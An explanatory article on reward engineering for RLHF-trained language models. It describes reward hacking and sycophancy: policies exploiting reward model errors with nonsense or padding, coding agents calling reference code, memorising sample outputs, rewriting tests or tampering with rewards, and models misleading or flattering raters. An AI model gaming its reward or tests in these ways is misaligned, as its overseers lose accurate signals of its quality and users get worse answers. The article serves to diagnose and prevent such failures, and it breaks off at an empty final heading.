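# Reward engineering in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how to avoid degenerate optima

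## How training on human feedback can settle on a degenerate optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to give each response a numerical score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method famous in 2022, and it remains a common step in turning a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

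Reward engineering is the design of the score that a model is trained to maximize. Most of the difficulty arises because the score is only a proxy for what the designer wants. After enough training, a model may produce padding, flattery or gibberish that scores higher than anything a sensible writer would produce.

### The pipeline

The usual pipeline has three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the first, called supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that can already predict text and train it to imitate good responses that people have written to prompts. Good responses are expensive to collect, though, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

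The second stage collects comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer. That answer was more accurate, longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led the rater to prefer it.

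A reward model turns many such choices into a score. Typically it is a pretrained language model in which developers have swapped the final layer for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula predicts that two responses with equal scores will each win half the time. A response with a lead of 1 point is predicted to win 73% of the time, with 2 points 88%, and with 5 points more than 99%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, so the comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores.

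The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates responses, called rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn. It then rewards the policy for beating that prediction and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant that DeepSeek used for its R1 model, has no critic and instead compares each rollout's reward with the average for a group of rollouts from the same prompt.

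With either algorithm, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of straying is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one, averaged over the responses that the policy now produces. The whole objective is then to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

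where E is the average over prompts and rollouts, π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

### The ideal solution, and what it does with rare responses

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy, p, gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. Writing out the KL divergence from any candidate policy q to p and rearranging shows that the objective equals β · (log Z − KL(q ‖ p)). Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same,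 so p is the unique maximum. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, starts from the same formula, so changing the algorithm does not by itself change the optimal policy.

The formula multiplies a response's old probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, so when β is small, a small lead in reward can offset a large difference in probability. A response a hundred times rarer than another needs a reward only 4.6β higher to become equally likely. At β = 0.1 that is 0.46 points, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons.

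Reward models also make mistakes, and optimisation tends to find them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this happens because optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual responses, which the reward model's training data hardly covered. Overestimates affect the policy more than underestimates do. If the reward model scores a strange response far too low, the policy stops producing something it almost never produced anyway, but if the score is far too high, the probability of that response increases exponentially with the score.

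Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt well 89% of the time, pads its answer 10% of the time and produces nonsense 1% of the time. Raters like the padded answers somewhat better, so good answers have a reward of 1 and padded ones 2. Nonsense has a reward of 6, which is simply an error of the reward model. For β = 1, multiply 0.89 by e, 0.10 by e² and 0.01 by e⁶. The results are 2.42, 0.74 and 4.03, so nonsense takes 4.03 parts out of 7.19, or 56%. The same sum for other values gives this:

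| Policy | Good | Padded | Nonsense | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89% | 10% | 1% | 1.15 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 76% | 14% | 10% | 1.66 | 0.17 |
| β = 1 | 34% | 10% | 56% | 3.91 | 1.93 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99% | 5.97 | 4.53 |

The average reward rises in every row, so someone watching only that number would think training was going well. Nonsense becomes more common than good answers at a β of about 1.1.

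Fixing the worst flaw in a reward can lead the policy to exploit the next one. Padding at first becomes slightly more common, then disappears because nonsense gets a higher reward. When the reward model is corrected to give nonsense a reward of 0, padding returns, appearing in 45% of responses at β = 0.5 and 86% at β = 0.25.

These figures describe the ideal solution, and real training only moves towards it. Training can't reinforce a response that never appears in the rollouts, however high its reward would be. But nonsense with a probability of 1% appears about once in every hundred rollouts, and training makes it more likely each time.

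One might object that the example is rigged, since its reward ranks the good answers last and any optimisation at all does harm. Real reward models are better than that. A milder case from Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, suggests this is not much comfort. The reference policy produces three responses with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the reference policy's own output this is a rather good reward, with a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability. As β falls, average acceptability first rises from 0.74 to about 0.86, because the policy drops the mediocre response. Then the rare response, with its lead of 0.02, takes over, and acceptability sinks towards 0.4. (Gans gives the starting point and the limit; the peak follows from the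 same numbers.)

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. Overoptimisation occurs when training continues past the point where real quality starts to fall as the proxy reward rises. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that overoptimisation also occurs outside reinforcement learning, in best-of-n sampling, which just draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

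Gans also proves the converse, that when the reward equals true acceptability, the tilt cannot lower quality at any β. So designers need the penalty to protect quality because their rewards differ from true acceptability.

### Where the wrong ranking comes from

A degenerate optimum is a policy that scores highly on the proxy reward but does badly at what the designer wanted. This behaviour is usually called reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the task. Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if it ranks responses differently from the designer's true objective. They classify reward hacking by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as length to the test suites and logs of the surrounding system. For repairing the reward, it seems more useful to ask what caused the wrong ranking.

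The error may come from the reward model, which fails to predict that raters would reject the response if they saw it. The nonsense in the example is an error of this kind. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a more natural one. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen such overlong answers in their own experiments. More comparisons can correct an error like this if they cover the responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

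The error may instead come from the raters, in which case the reward model correctly predicts that people will pick the padded answer. In an early OpenAI experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it, and the people watching approved. Flattery is another example, when raters prefer answers that agree with them. A larger or better-fitted reward model does not correct such a bias and may well learn it more accurately. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not detect this kind of bias, because their gold reward (a stronger measure of quality that checks the proxy) was a large reward model instead of human raters, and whatever that model preferred counted as right.

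The objective may also leave out something that matters. Raters judge what they were instructed to judge, and the reward model learns only that. If raters only have to pick the summary that reads better, nobody checks the summaries against the source. A reward for correct final answers has the same gap. Wang and colleagues point out that a sound deduction and a lucky guess with an invented justification earn the same score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of measured qualities must under-invest in the ones the measurement omits. A related problem is an objective that includes everything but with the wrong weights. Pan and colleagues, whose taxonomy *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites, treat misweighting as a separate type, alongside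 errors of scope and "ontological" errors, where the proxy captures the wrong version of a concept.

The same symptom can have different causes. A model may pad its answers because the reward model extrapolated a real link between length and quality too far, because hurried raters mistook length for effort, or because nobody told the raters that the reader's time counts. The padded text looks the same in each case, but the fixes differ. The first cause calls for new comparisons of long answers, the second for better judging, and the third for a changed objective.

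### When the optimiser is at fault

A degenerate optimum can look like an optimisation failure. If the learning rate is too high, or the critic predicts badly, a policy can collapse into repeating one phrase. Redesigning the reward will not help in those cases, because the reward is not the cause. A reasonable first check is to see what reward the broken output receives. A low reward for the repetition points to an optimisation failure, while a high reward means the policy has reached a degenerate optimum.

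Loss of variety is harder to classify. Dymetman considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all correct answers in their original proportions, so the objective doesn't favour variety. Some developers do drop the penalty when they train models on long reasoning. If the penalty is kept and its weight β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers. This limit is benign because it keeps the correct answers in their original proportions.

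However, a real network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly. Dymetman argues that a small β then drives it towards a handful of reliable answers. In a toy example with five possible responses, one candidate policy is 93% correct and almost matches the ideal mix. Another is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. When β is small enough, the second policy scores better on the training objective.

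*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* claims that even the ideal solution tends to be concentrated when regularisation is weak and rewards are equal. The tilting formula makes this plausible, because two correct answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so an answer that policy rarely gave stays rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. A policy that has lost its variety may therefore be a correct solution to a badly chosen objective, in which case a better optimiser would only reach it sooner.

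### Goodhart's law, and why noise alone does not lower quality

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an older wording, in which statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. Neither version explains how the collapse happens or implies that quality must get worse, rather than improve less than the measure does.

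The simplest mechanism is noise. Let the proxy equal true quality plus an independent random error. Choosing responses with a high proxy score then means choosing partly for quality and partly for luck. When both are normally distributed, the expected quality at a given proxy score is

mean quality + (proxy − mean proxy) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

where V stands for variance. If the error varies as much as the quality does, half of every point gained is real. If the error's variance is four times as large, a fifth is. The name for this is regressional Goodhart. It is disappointing, but the real share never drops below zero, and Gao and colleagues draw the consequence: if noise of this sort were the whole story, quality would keep rising along with the proxy. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so something else must be going on.

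The tilted solution leads to the same conclusion. Gans splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. If the spurious part is independent of acceptability, it contributes the same average factor at every level of quality, and dividing by Z cancels that factor. Quality then improves just as it would have without the error. For quality to fall, large positive errors have to be more common among bad responses than among good ones. In the 1% nonsense example, the reward model errs only on the worst response.

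Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, add an exception. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and if quality has no upper bound, quality rises without limit as β shrinks. If the error is heavy-tailed, this is no longer guaranteed, because some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, yet no higher quality than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, both small and now old, and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They therefore attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues saw to dependence between error and quality, but allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

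Optimizing a reward can fail even when its errors average out. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward whose error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among middling responses. Selecting hard for a high score then yields middling responses, because only those can score too high by chance.

Gao and colleagues expect that errors concentrate on bad responses mainly because of what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy outside the range of responses on which the reward model was trained, where the features that used to accompany quality no longer do. This is an interpretation of their curves, and they did not test it separately. They also describe a causal version, in which length and quality go together in ordinary answers because informative answers have more of both, so forcing up the length does not improve quality. That wastes effort, much as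 noise does, but would not by itself make quality decline.

The remaining possibility is that a policy acts adversarially and manipulates its own evaluation. Gao and colleagues set this possibility aside in 2022 because their models were too weak to do it. In 2026, Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and tampering with the reward among the typical patterns of reward hacking in coding agents.

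## Deciding what to reward and testing the choice before training

A designer first has to decide where the score for each behaviour will come from. People want an assistant that can do arithmetic and write a kind condolence letter, but a program can check only the arithmetic.

Daniel Dewey, whom the AI alignment wiki Arbital credits with the term "reward engineering", argued in 2014 that designing rewards becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous. In his 2016 essay "The reward engineering problem", Paul Christiano asked how to evaluate a system so that its best strategy is to behave well. One of his worries was that the evaluator may know less about an action than the system that took it. Suppose a system has to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with small changes. The system needs only one source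 picture, but the evaluator would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying, so even a much smarter evaluator could miss it. The choice of reward signal therefore depends largely on what the evaluator can find out about a response with a reasonable amount of work.

### What each signal can detect

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards by source into rules, language models that act as judges, and models that learn from labelled preferences. Splitting the last group by who supplied the labels is useful because experts and ordinary users make different mistakes.

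| Signal | Detects | Misses | How a policy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparisons | Subtle errors, poor judgement, unsuitable tone | Whatever takes longer to check than the expert has | Errors that look professional |
| User ratings | Whether the answer pleased the person who asked | Errors the user can't recognise, harm that appears later | Agreement, praise, attractive formatting |
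| Programmatic checks | Exact properties, such as a final number or a passed test | Everything the program doesn't compute | Hard-coded outputs, copied solutions |
| Model-graded criteria | Qualities that someone can describe in words | Whatever the criteria omit or the grader can't judge | Text that fits the wording of a criterion but not its purpose |

A model can use shortcuts to exploit a reward computed by a program, even though flattery won't raise its score. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics cards. In early experiments, small models often called the reference implementation they were supposed to replace. On a problem that is too hard for the model, such a response may be the only rollout in its group that receives any reward. GRPO divides the difference between each rollout's reward and the group average by the group's standard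 deviation, so a lone success among 16 rollouts is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and training reinforces it strongly. Switching to a more capable base model helped, but that model still rewrote only the simple operations and left the computationally demanding ones unchanged. The developers then gave zero reward to any response that used the reference library's functional operators.

Hidden tests can make shortcuts useless. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 rollouts from a model trained on programming problems. Sixty contained a hack, mostly memorised sample outputs, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. Vague tasks seem to make hacking more likely. In *EvilGenie* (2025), coding agents hacked the reward far more often on ambiguous problems, though only nine of the 154 were ambiguous.

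User ratings have the opposite weakness. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, offers a ranking with "style control". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that this tries to separate the effect of length and formatting from that of content. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that annotators prefer flattering answers to correct ones at non-trivial rates. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become sycophantic after the company added users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward. Users do know better than anyone whether an answer solved their problem, but it seems safer to use their ratings to find prompts where the model does badly than to maximise them.

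Model-graded criteria extend automatic scoring to long answers. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, each question has its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. *DR Tulu* argues that concrete criteria leave less room for the judge's biases, although badly written ones cause other failures.

Cheng proposes learning what people reject instead of what they prefer. Preferences mix many qualities whose weights change with context, whereas a factual error or a broken format can be checked on its own. This is a position paper without new experiments, and Cheng grants that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture with prohibitions. The paper also claims that after enough prohibitions, any remaining response is approximately acceptable, but an empty response breaks none of them. Cheng relies on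 the competence the model acquired in pretraining to produce good responses within the prohibitions, but a reward made only of prohibitions doesn't reward the policy for continuing to use that competence. Prohibitions are probably better as one part of a reward.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for mathematics, coding and logic when it trained R1. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company had found such models open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek instead rewarded the first version, R1-Zero, for correct results and for the right format, with equal weight. A program checked the results by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against test cases. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024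 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

The KL penalty did little to protect this run, because its coefficient was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training with such a weak penalty requires a reward that is very hard to exploit.

DeepSeek did use learned reward models for writing and open-ended questions. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, balancing the lengths of the chosen and rejected ones. An earlier DeepSeek model had judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. DeepSeek's report documents a case in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces,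 a programming contest site, fell.

That example supports caution, but it is weaker evidence on reasoning than it may look. The helpfulness model had learned only from questions that didn't involve reasoning, so its failure on programming doesn't show how a reward model trained to judge reasoning would do. And the short exposure seems to have been worth a lot: on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage. (GPT-4 Turbo judged that benchmark, so this is one model's opinion of another, and the stage included other training too.)

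By November 2025 the same laboratory was training on a learned reward for mathematical proofs. Many proofs have no final number for a program to check, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0 and trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and predict the expert's score. The verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's verdict. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs, although the second model itself assigned those quality scores.

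The researchers then trained a proof-writing model with the verifier as its reward. As the model's proofs improved, they labelled new proofs that were hard to verify, at first with human help and later automatically, and retrained the verifier on them. R1's designers had wanted to avoid this extra work. With heavy computation at test time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, as graded by human experts. So a learned reward can remain useful under heavy optimisation, at least in mathematics and when its designers keep correcting it.

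According to Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms*, DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks in DeepSeek-V4 (2026). The policy itself acts as the judge, and training improves its judgements alongside its answers. Kili Technology, which has an interest in the matter as a data-labelling company, adds that this still requires evaluation data guided by rubrics. One risk is that a policy won't penalise mistakes it can't recognise.

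### Rewarding outcomes instead of presumed means

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) condense the advice of two standard textbooks into one rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." The usual example is a boat race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route instead of for progress, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

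Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent towards the real goal. It notes that shaping rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", which means the designer assigns a value to every situation and rewards the agent only for the change in that value. A boat then gains points when it sails forward and loses them when it returns, so a full circle earns nothing.

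Knox and colleagues argue that rewarding means is worse than rewarding outcomes, even though a designer must trade off outcomes too. Trading between two things people want, such as fuel and time, can leave them better off overall, but improving a means at the expense of an outcome leaves them worse off. For example, one driving reward the paper reviewed penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

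R1-Zero is an example of how the rule can help. DeepSeek did not reward the model for checking its work, yet words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. If DeepSeek had rewarded those words directly, the policy could have earned the reward by writing them without checking anything.

Rewarding outcomes rather than the presumed means to them has drawbacks. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) notes that a reward which matches the true measure of a task is often sparse, for example 1 on success and nothing before it, so the policy gets little guidance. A bigger problem for language models is that the outcome may not be observable. The result of career advice arrives years later, so a designer has to reward presumed means such as sound reasons and honest uncertainty. For a proof, the distinction between means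 and outcome almost disappears, since the reader wants the steps themselves.

An outcome reward also leaves out any outcome the designer forgot. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, which made its reasoning hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left performance in mathematics about the same and slightly reduced it in coding. That small loss may be acceptable if people need to read the reasoning, because readability is then one of the desired outcomes. If the only aim were better answers, adding the reward would have been a mistake.

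### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues turned their advice into eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Result for driving | Use for language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it reward means? | 13 of 19 papers clearly did | Look for points for headings, citations or reasoning steps |
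| 2. Does it agree where people agree? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked | Carries over directly |
| 3. What risk does it accept? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's | Compare guessing with admitting ignorance |
| 4. Can a policy learn a loophole? | One car always kept to the track's centre | Edit out the fault and score both versions |
| 5. Is an outcome missing? | Example: passenger comfort | Carries over, but a learned reward has no list to read |
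| 6. Does it count an outcome twice? | Example: collisions and repair costs | Look for several scores that all respond to length or tone |
| 7. Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had | Carries over |
| 8. Is the description complete? | 9 of 10 papers left something out | Carries over in part |

The second check compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. The third asks how likely success must be before a gamble is worth as much as a safe alternative. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the authors' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

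For a language model, the safe alternative to guessing is often to say "I don't know". Many correctness checks give 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

Trial and error is a problem because the designer adjusts the reward to suit one algorithm and, usually, short test runs. Knox and colleagues suspect that the final run is then longer than the tests. This is particularly risky with language models, since overoptimisation may appear only beyond the length of the tests. Knox and colleagues do accept changing a reward when watching a policy has taught the designer something about what the task requires.

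The eighth check is to specify the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and the length of a time step. It carries over least well to language-model training, which Yang and colleagues note commonly sets the discount factor to 1 and gives a single reward at the end. The set of prompts, the length limit and the version of the grader matter more in that setting.

The first, fifth and sixth checks are harder to apply to a learned reward model because it has no written terms to inspect. Knox and colleagues suggest applying their checks to learned rewards as well, which the designer has to do by scoring examples. Their survey shows that the checks find flaws, but not that passing them leads to better policies.

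### A test on paper

The second and fourth checks combine into a test that takes about an hour and needs no training. The designer writes several responses to one prompt, including some that a lazy or dishonest writer might produce, and ranks them by how well they match the desired behavior, preferably before seeing any scores. The designer then scores them with the proposed reward and looks for pairs in which the worse response scores higher.

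In this example, a user writes that £1,000 at 5% interest a year will be £1,500 after ten years, and asks whether that's right. The interest compounds, so the correct total is about £1,629. The proposed reward adds 1 point if the response contains the correct figure, up to 1 for warmth and up to 1 for thoroughness, with a judge model marking the last two. The marks below are invented but plausible.

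| Response, in intended order | Figure | Warmth | Thoroughness | Proposed reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: corrects the figure and explains why | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Padded: the same in 400 words | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Evasive: praises the user and offers both figures | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Refusal: declines to give financial advice | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
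| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering: congratulates the user on £1,500 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The flattering response ranks last because it leaves the user with a false belief, which an empty one doesn't. The proposed reward reverses four of the 15 possible pairs and ties one. The padded and evasive responses score higher than the direct one, and the flattering response scores higher than both the refusal and the empty response. Under the tilting formula from the previous section, the padded response's half-point lead multiplies its odds over the direct answer by about 148 at β = 0.1.

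Each reversal suggests a fix. The check for the figure should score the figure the response commits to, so the revised version gives 2 points for £1,629, 0 for no commitment and −2 for a wrong figure. It also stops rewarding thoroughness and deducts a point from any response of more than 100 words. With these changes, and warmth scored as before, the reward ranks the responses in the right order.

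The gaps between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the model might get the sum wrong. A direct answer scores 2.5 if right, a confident wrong one −1, and a refusal 0.5, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing once the chance of being right exceeds 43%. A designer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is at least 80% would have to lower the score of the wrong answer to −7.5.

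No such test can guarantee that a reward is safe to optimize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, if all stochastic policies are allowed and neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, any difference in how the two rank policies means the proxy can rise while the true reward falls. Six responses to one prompt are also a tiny sample. The 100-word limit would fail on a request for an essay, for example, so the designer should repeat the test on prompts that call for long answers, prompts where refusal is correct, and prompts where the user is right.

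The bad responses should also suit the reward signal being tested. For a programmatic check on code, they should include one that returns memorised sample outputs and one that calls the reference solution. Running the second one through the grader would have exposed *Kevin*'s first loophole before training.

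## Collecting preference data and removing misleading cues

To reward what people prefer, a designer has to collect their comparisons of responses. The reward model will learn whatever patterns those comparisons contain, including misleading cues such as length, bullet points or agreement with the user, which are correlated with preferred responses but don't make them better. Careful collection keeps some of these cues out of the data. The designer has to find the rest afterwards, and removing them has proved harder than finding them.

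### Instructions, prompts and pairs

Collecting preference data starts with written instructions that tell raters what to judge. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes these instructions as intricate, with many corner cases and priorities that the developer and the data company have to agree on. Raters told only to choose "the better response" would each have to decide how much accuracy counts against tone or length. Even a brief phrase may affect their ratings. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the responses, and the raters heavily favoured formatted answers. Nobody tested whether the wording contributed, but instructions that mention formatting should probably say when it helps.

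Raters also need to know whose perspective to judge from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three public datasets that handle this differently. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to capture differences in values. The results below show that raters can prefer responses with a particular cue in one of these settings and reject them in another.

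The choice of prompts and response pairs limits what a reward model can learn from comparisons. If the users in the prompts are always right, the response that agrees with them will usually be the better one, and the reward model can't learn that agreement is sometimes a fault. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that only a pair with one agreeing and one correcting response can shift the scores of agreement and correction relative to each other. If a model agrees with a mistaken user 95% of the time, fewer than one in ten pairs sampled from it will be of this kind. The designer may therefore have to construct some, for instance by telling the model to check the user's claim before writing one of the two responses.

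Lambert gives an example of a pair constructed for a different purpose. A model is asked for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then for the poem without that condition, and the first poem is labeled as the preferred response to the full request. A preferred response only has to be better than its rival, and Lambert notes that models can learn even from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

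### Agreement, ties and strength of preference

If several people judge the same pairs, the designer can measure how far they agree, but the result means little unless it is compared with the agreement expected by chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs for five different cues. They counted a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds, and the averages ran from 71.9% to 85.7%. Three people choosing at random would average 75%, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. The raters therefore did no better than chance on pairs that differed in length (71.9%) or flattery (74.1%).

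High agreement among raters doesn't prove that they are accurate, because they can make the same mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether computer programs were correct. Two people's verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, but the verdicts' correlation with actual correctness was only 0.49.

The rating scale determines how raters record close calls. Lambert describes a five-point scale, which runs from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Forcing a choice between equally good answers seems risky because raters may decide by length or layout, the easiest differences to see.

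Discarding ties loses information that can be useful in training. The designer can enter a tie in the Bradley-Terry formula as half a win for each response, and the formula then fits best when the two scores are equal. So if raters call a tie between a short answer and a long one, training on that pair pushes the reward model to give the extra length no credit.

Reward model training mostly discards the strength of a preference. In its early work with the eight-point scale, Anthropic reduced each rating to a win or a loss before training the reward model. Bradley-Terry can recover strength from frequency, since a response that wins 88% of the time gets a larger score advantage than one that wins 73%. But with a single judgement per pair, a slight preference and an overwhelming one produce the same label.

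### Collecting again from the current policy

Training moves the policy away from the responses that raters judged, so developers collect new comparisons as it changes. In the earlier example of overrated nonsense, the reference policy produced nonsense 1% of the time, so only about 20 out of 1,000 pairs would compare it with a better response. After training at β = 1, the policy produced nonsense 56% of the time, so 1,000 new pairs would contain about 490 such comparisons. Raters would reject the nonsense, and a reward model retrained on their choices would stop rewarding it. Further training would then favor the next flaw, which in that example was padding, so one extra round of collection is rarely enough.

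Developers call data from the model in training "on-policy". Lambert uses the term loosely, for data from the current family of models, and treats its value as an important assumption of the whole process. Many believe this, but he grants that the need for such data "is not well documented". He points to reports on early versions of Claude and on Meta's Llama 2, which describe several rounds of training, with 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. He also cites *RewardBench 2*, a 2025 paper on evaluating reward models, for the finding that on-policy data works better for RLHF than popular datasets of other models' responses.

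A better model after repeated rounds of data collection doesn't show that fresh data caused the improvement, because later batches also bring more data, clearer instructions and more practised raters. A test would need to vary only which model wrote the responses. DeepSeek's work on proofs, in which researchers kept labelling new proofs that were hard for the verifier to judge, is encouraging but has the same limitation. The reasoning for why fresh data should help seems stronger than the direct evidence that it does.

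Repetition also has to fit into a contract. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches, which calibrate the raters, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team that can't train on each batch as it arrives pays for comparisons between responses from a model it no longer trusts.

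Fresh comparisons don't help, though, when the raters themselves prefer the wrong answer.

### How often raters reward agreement

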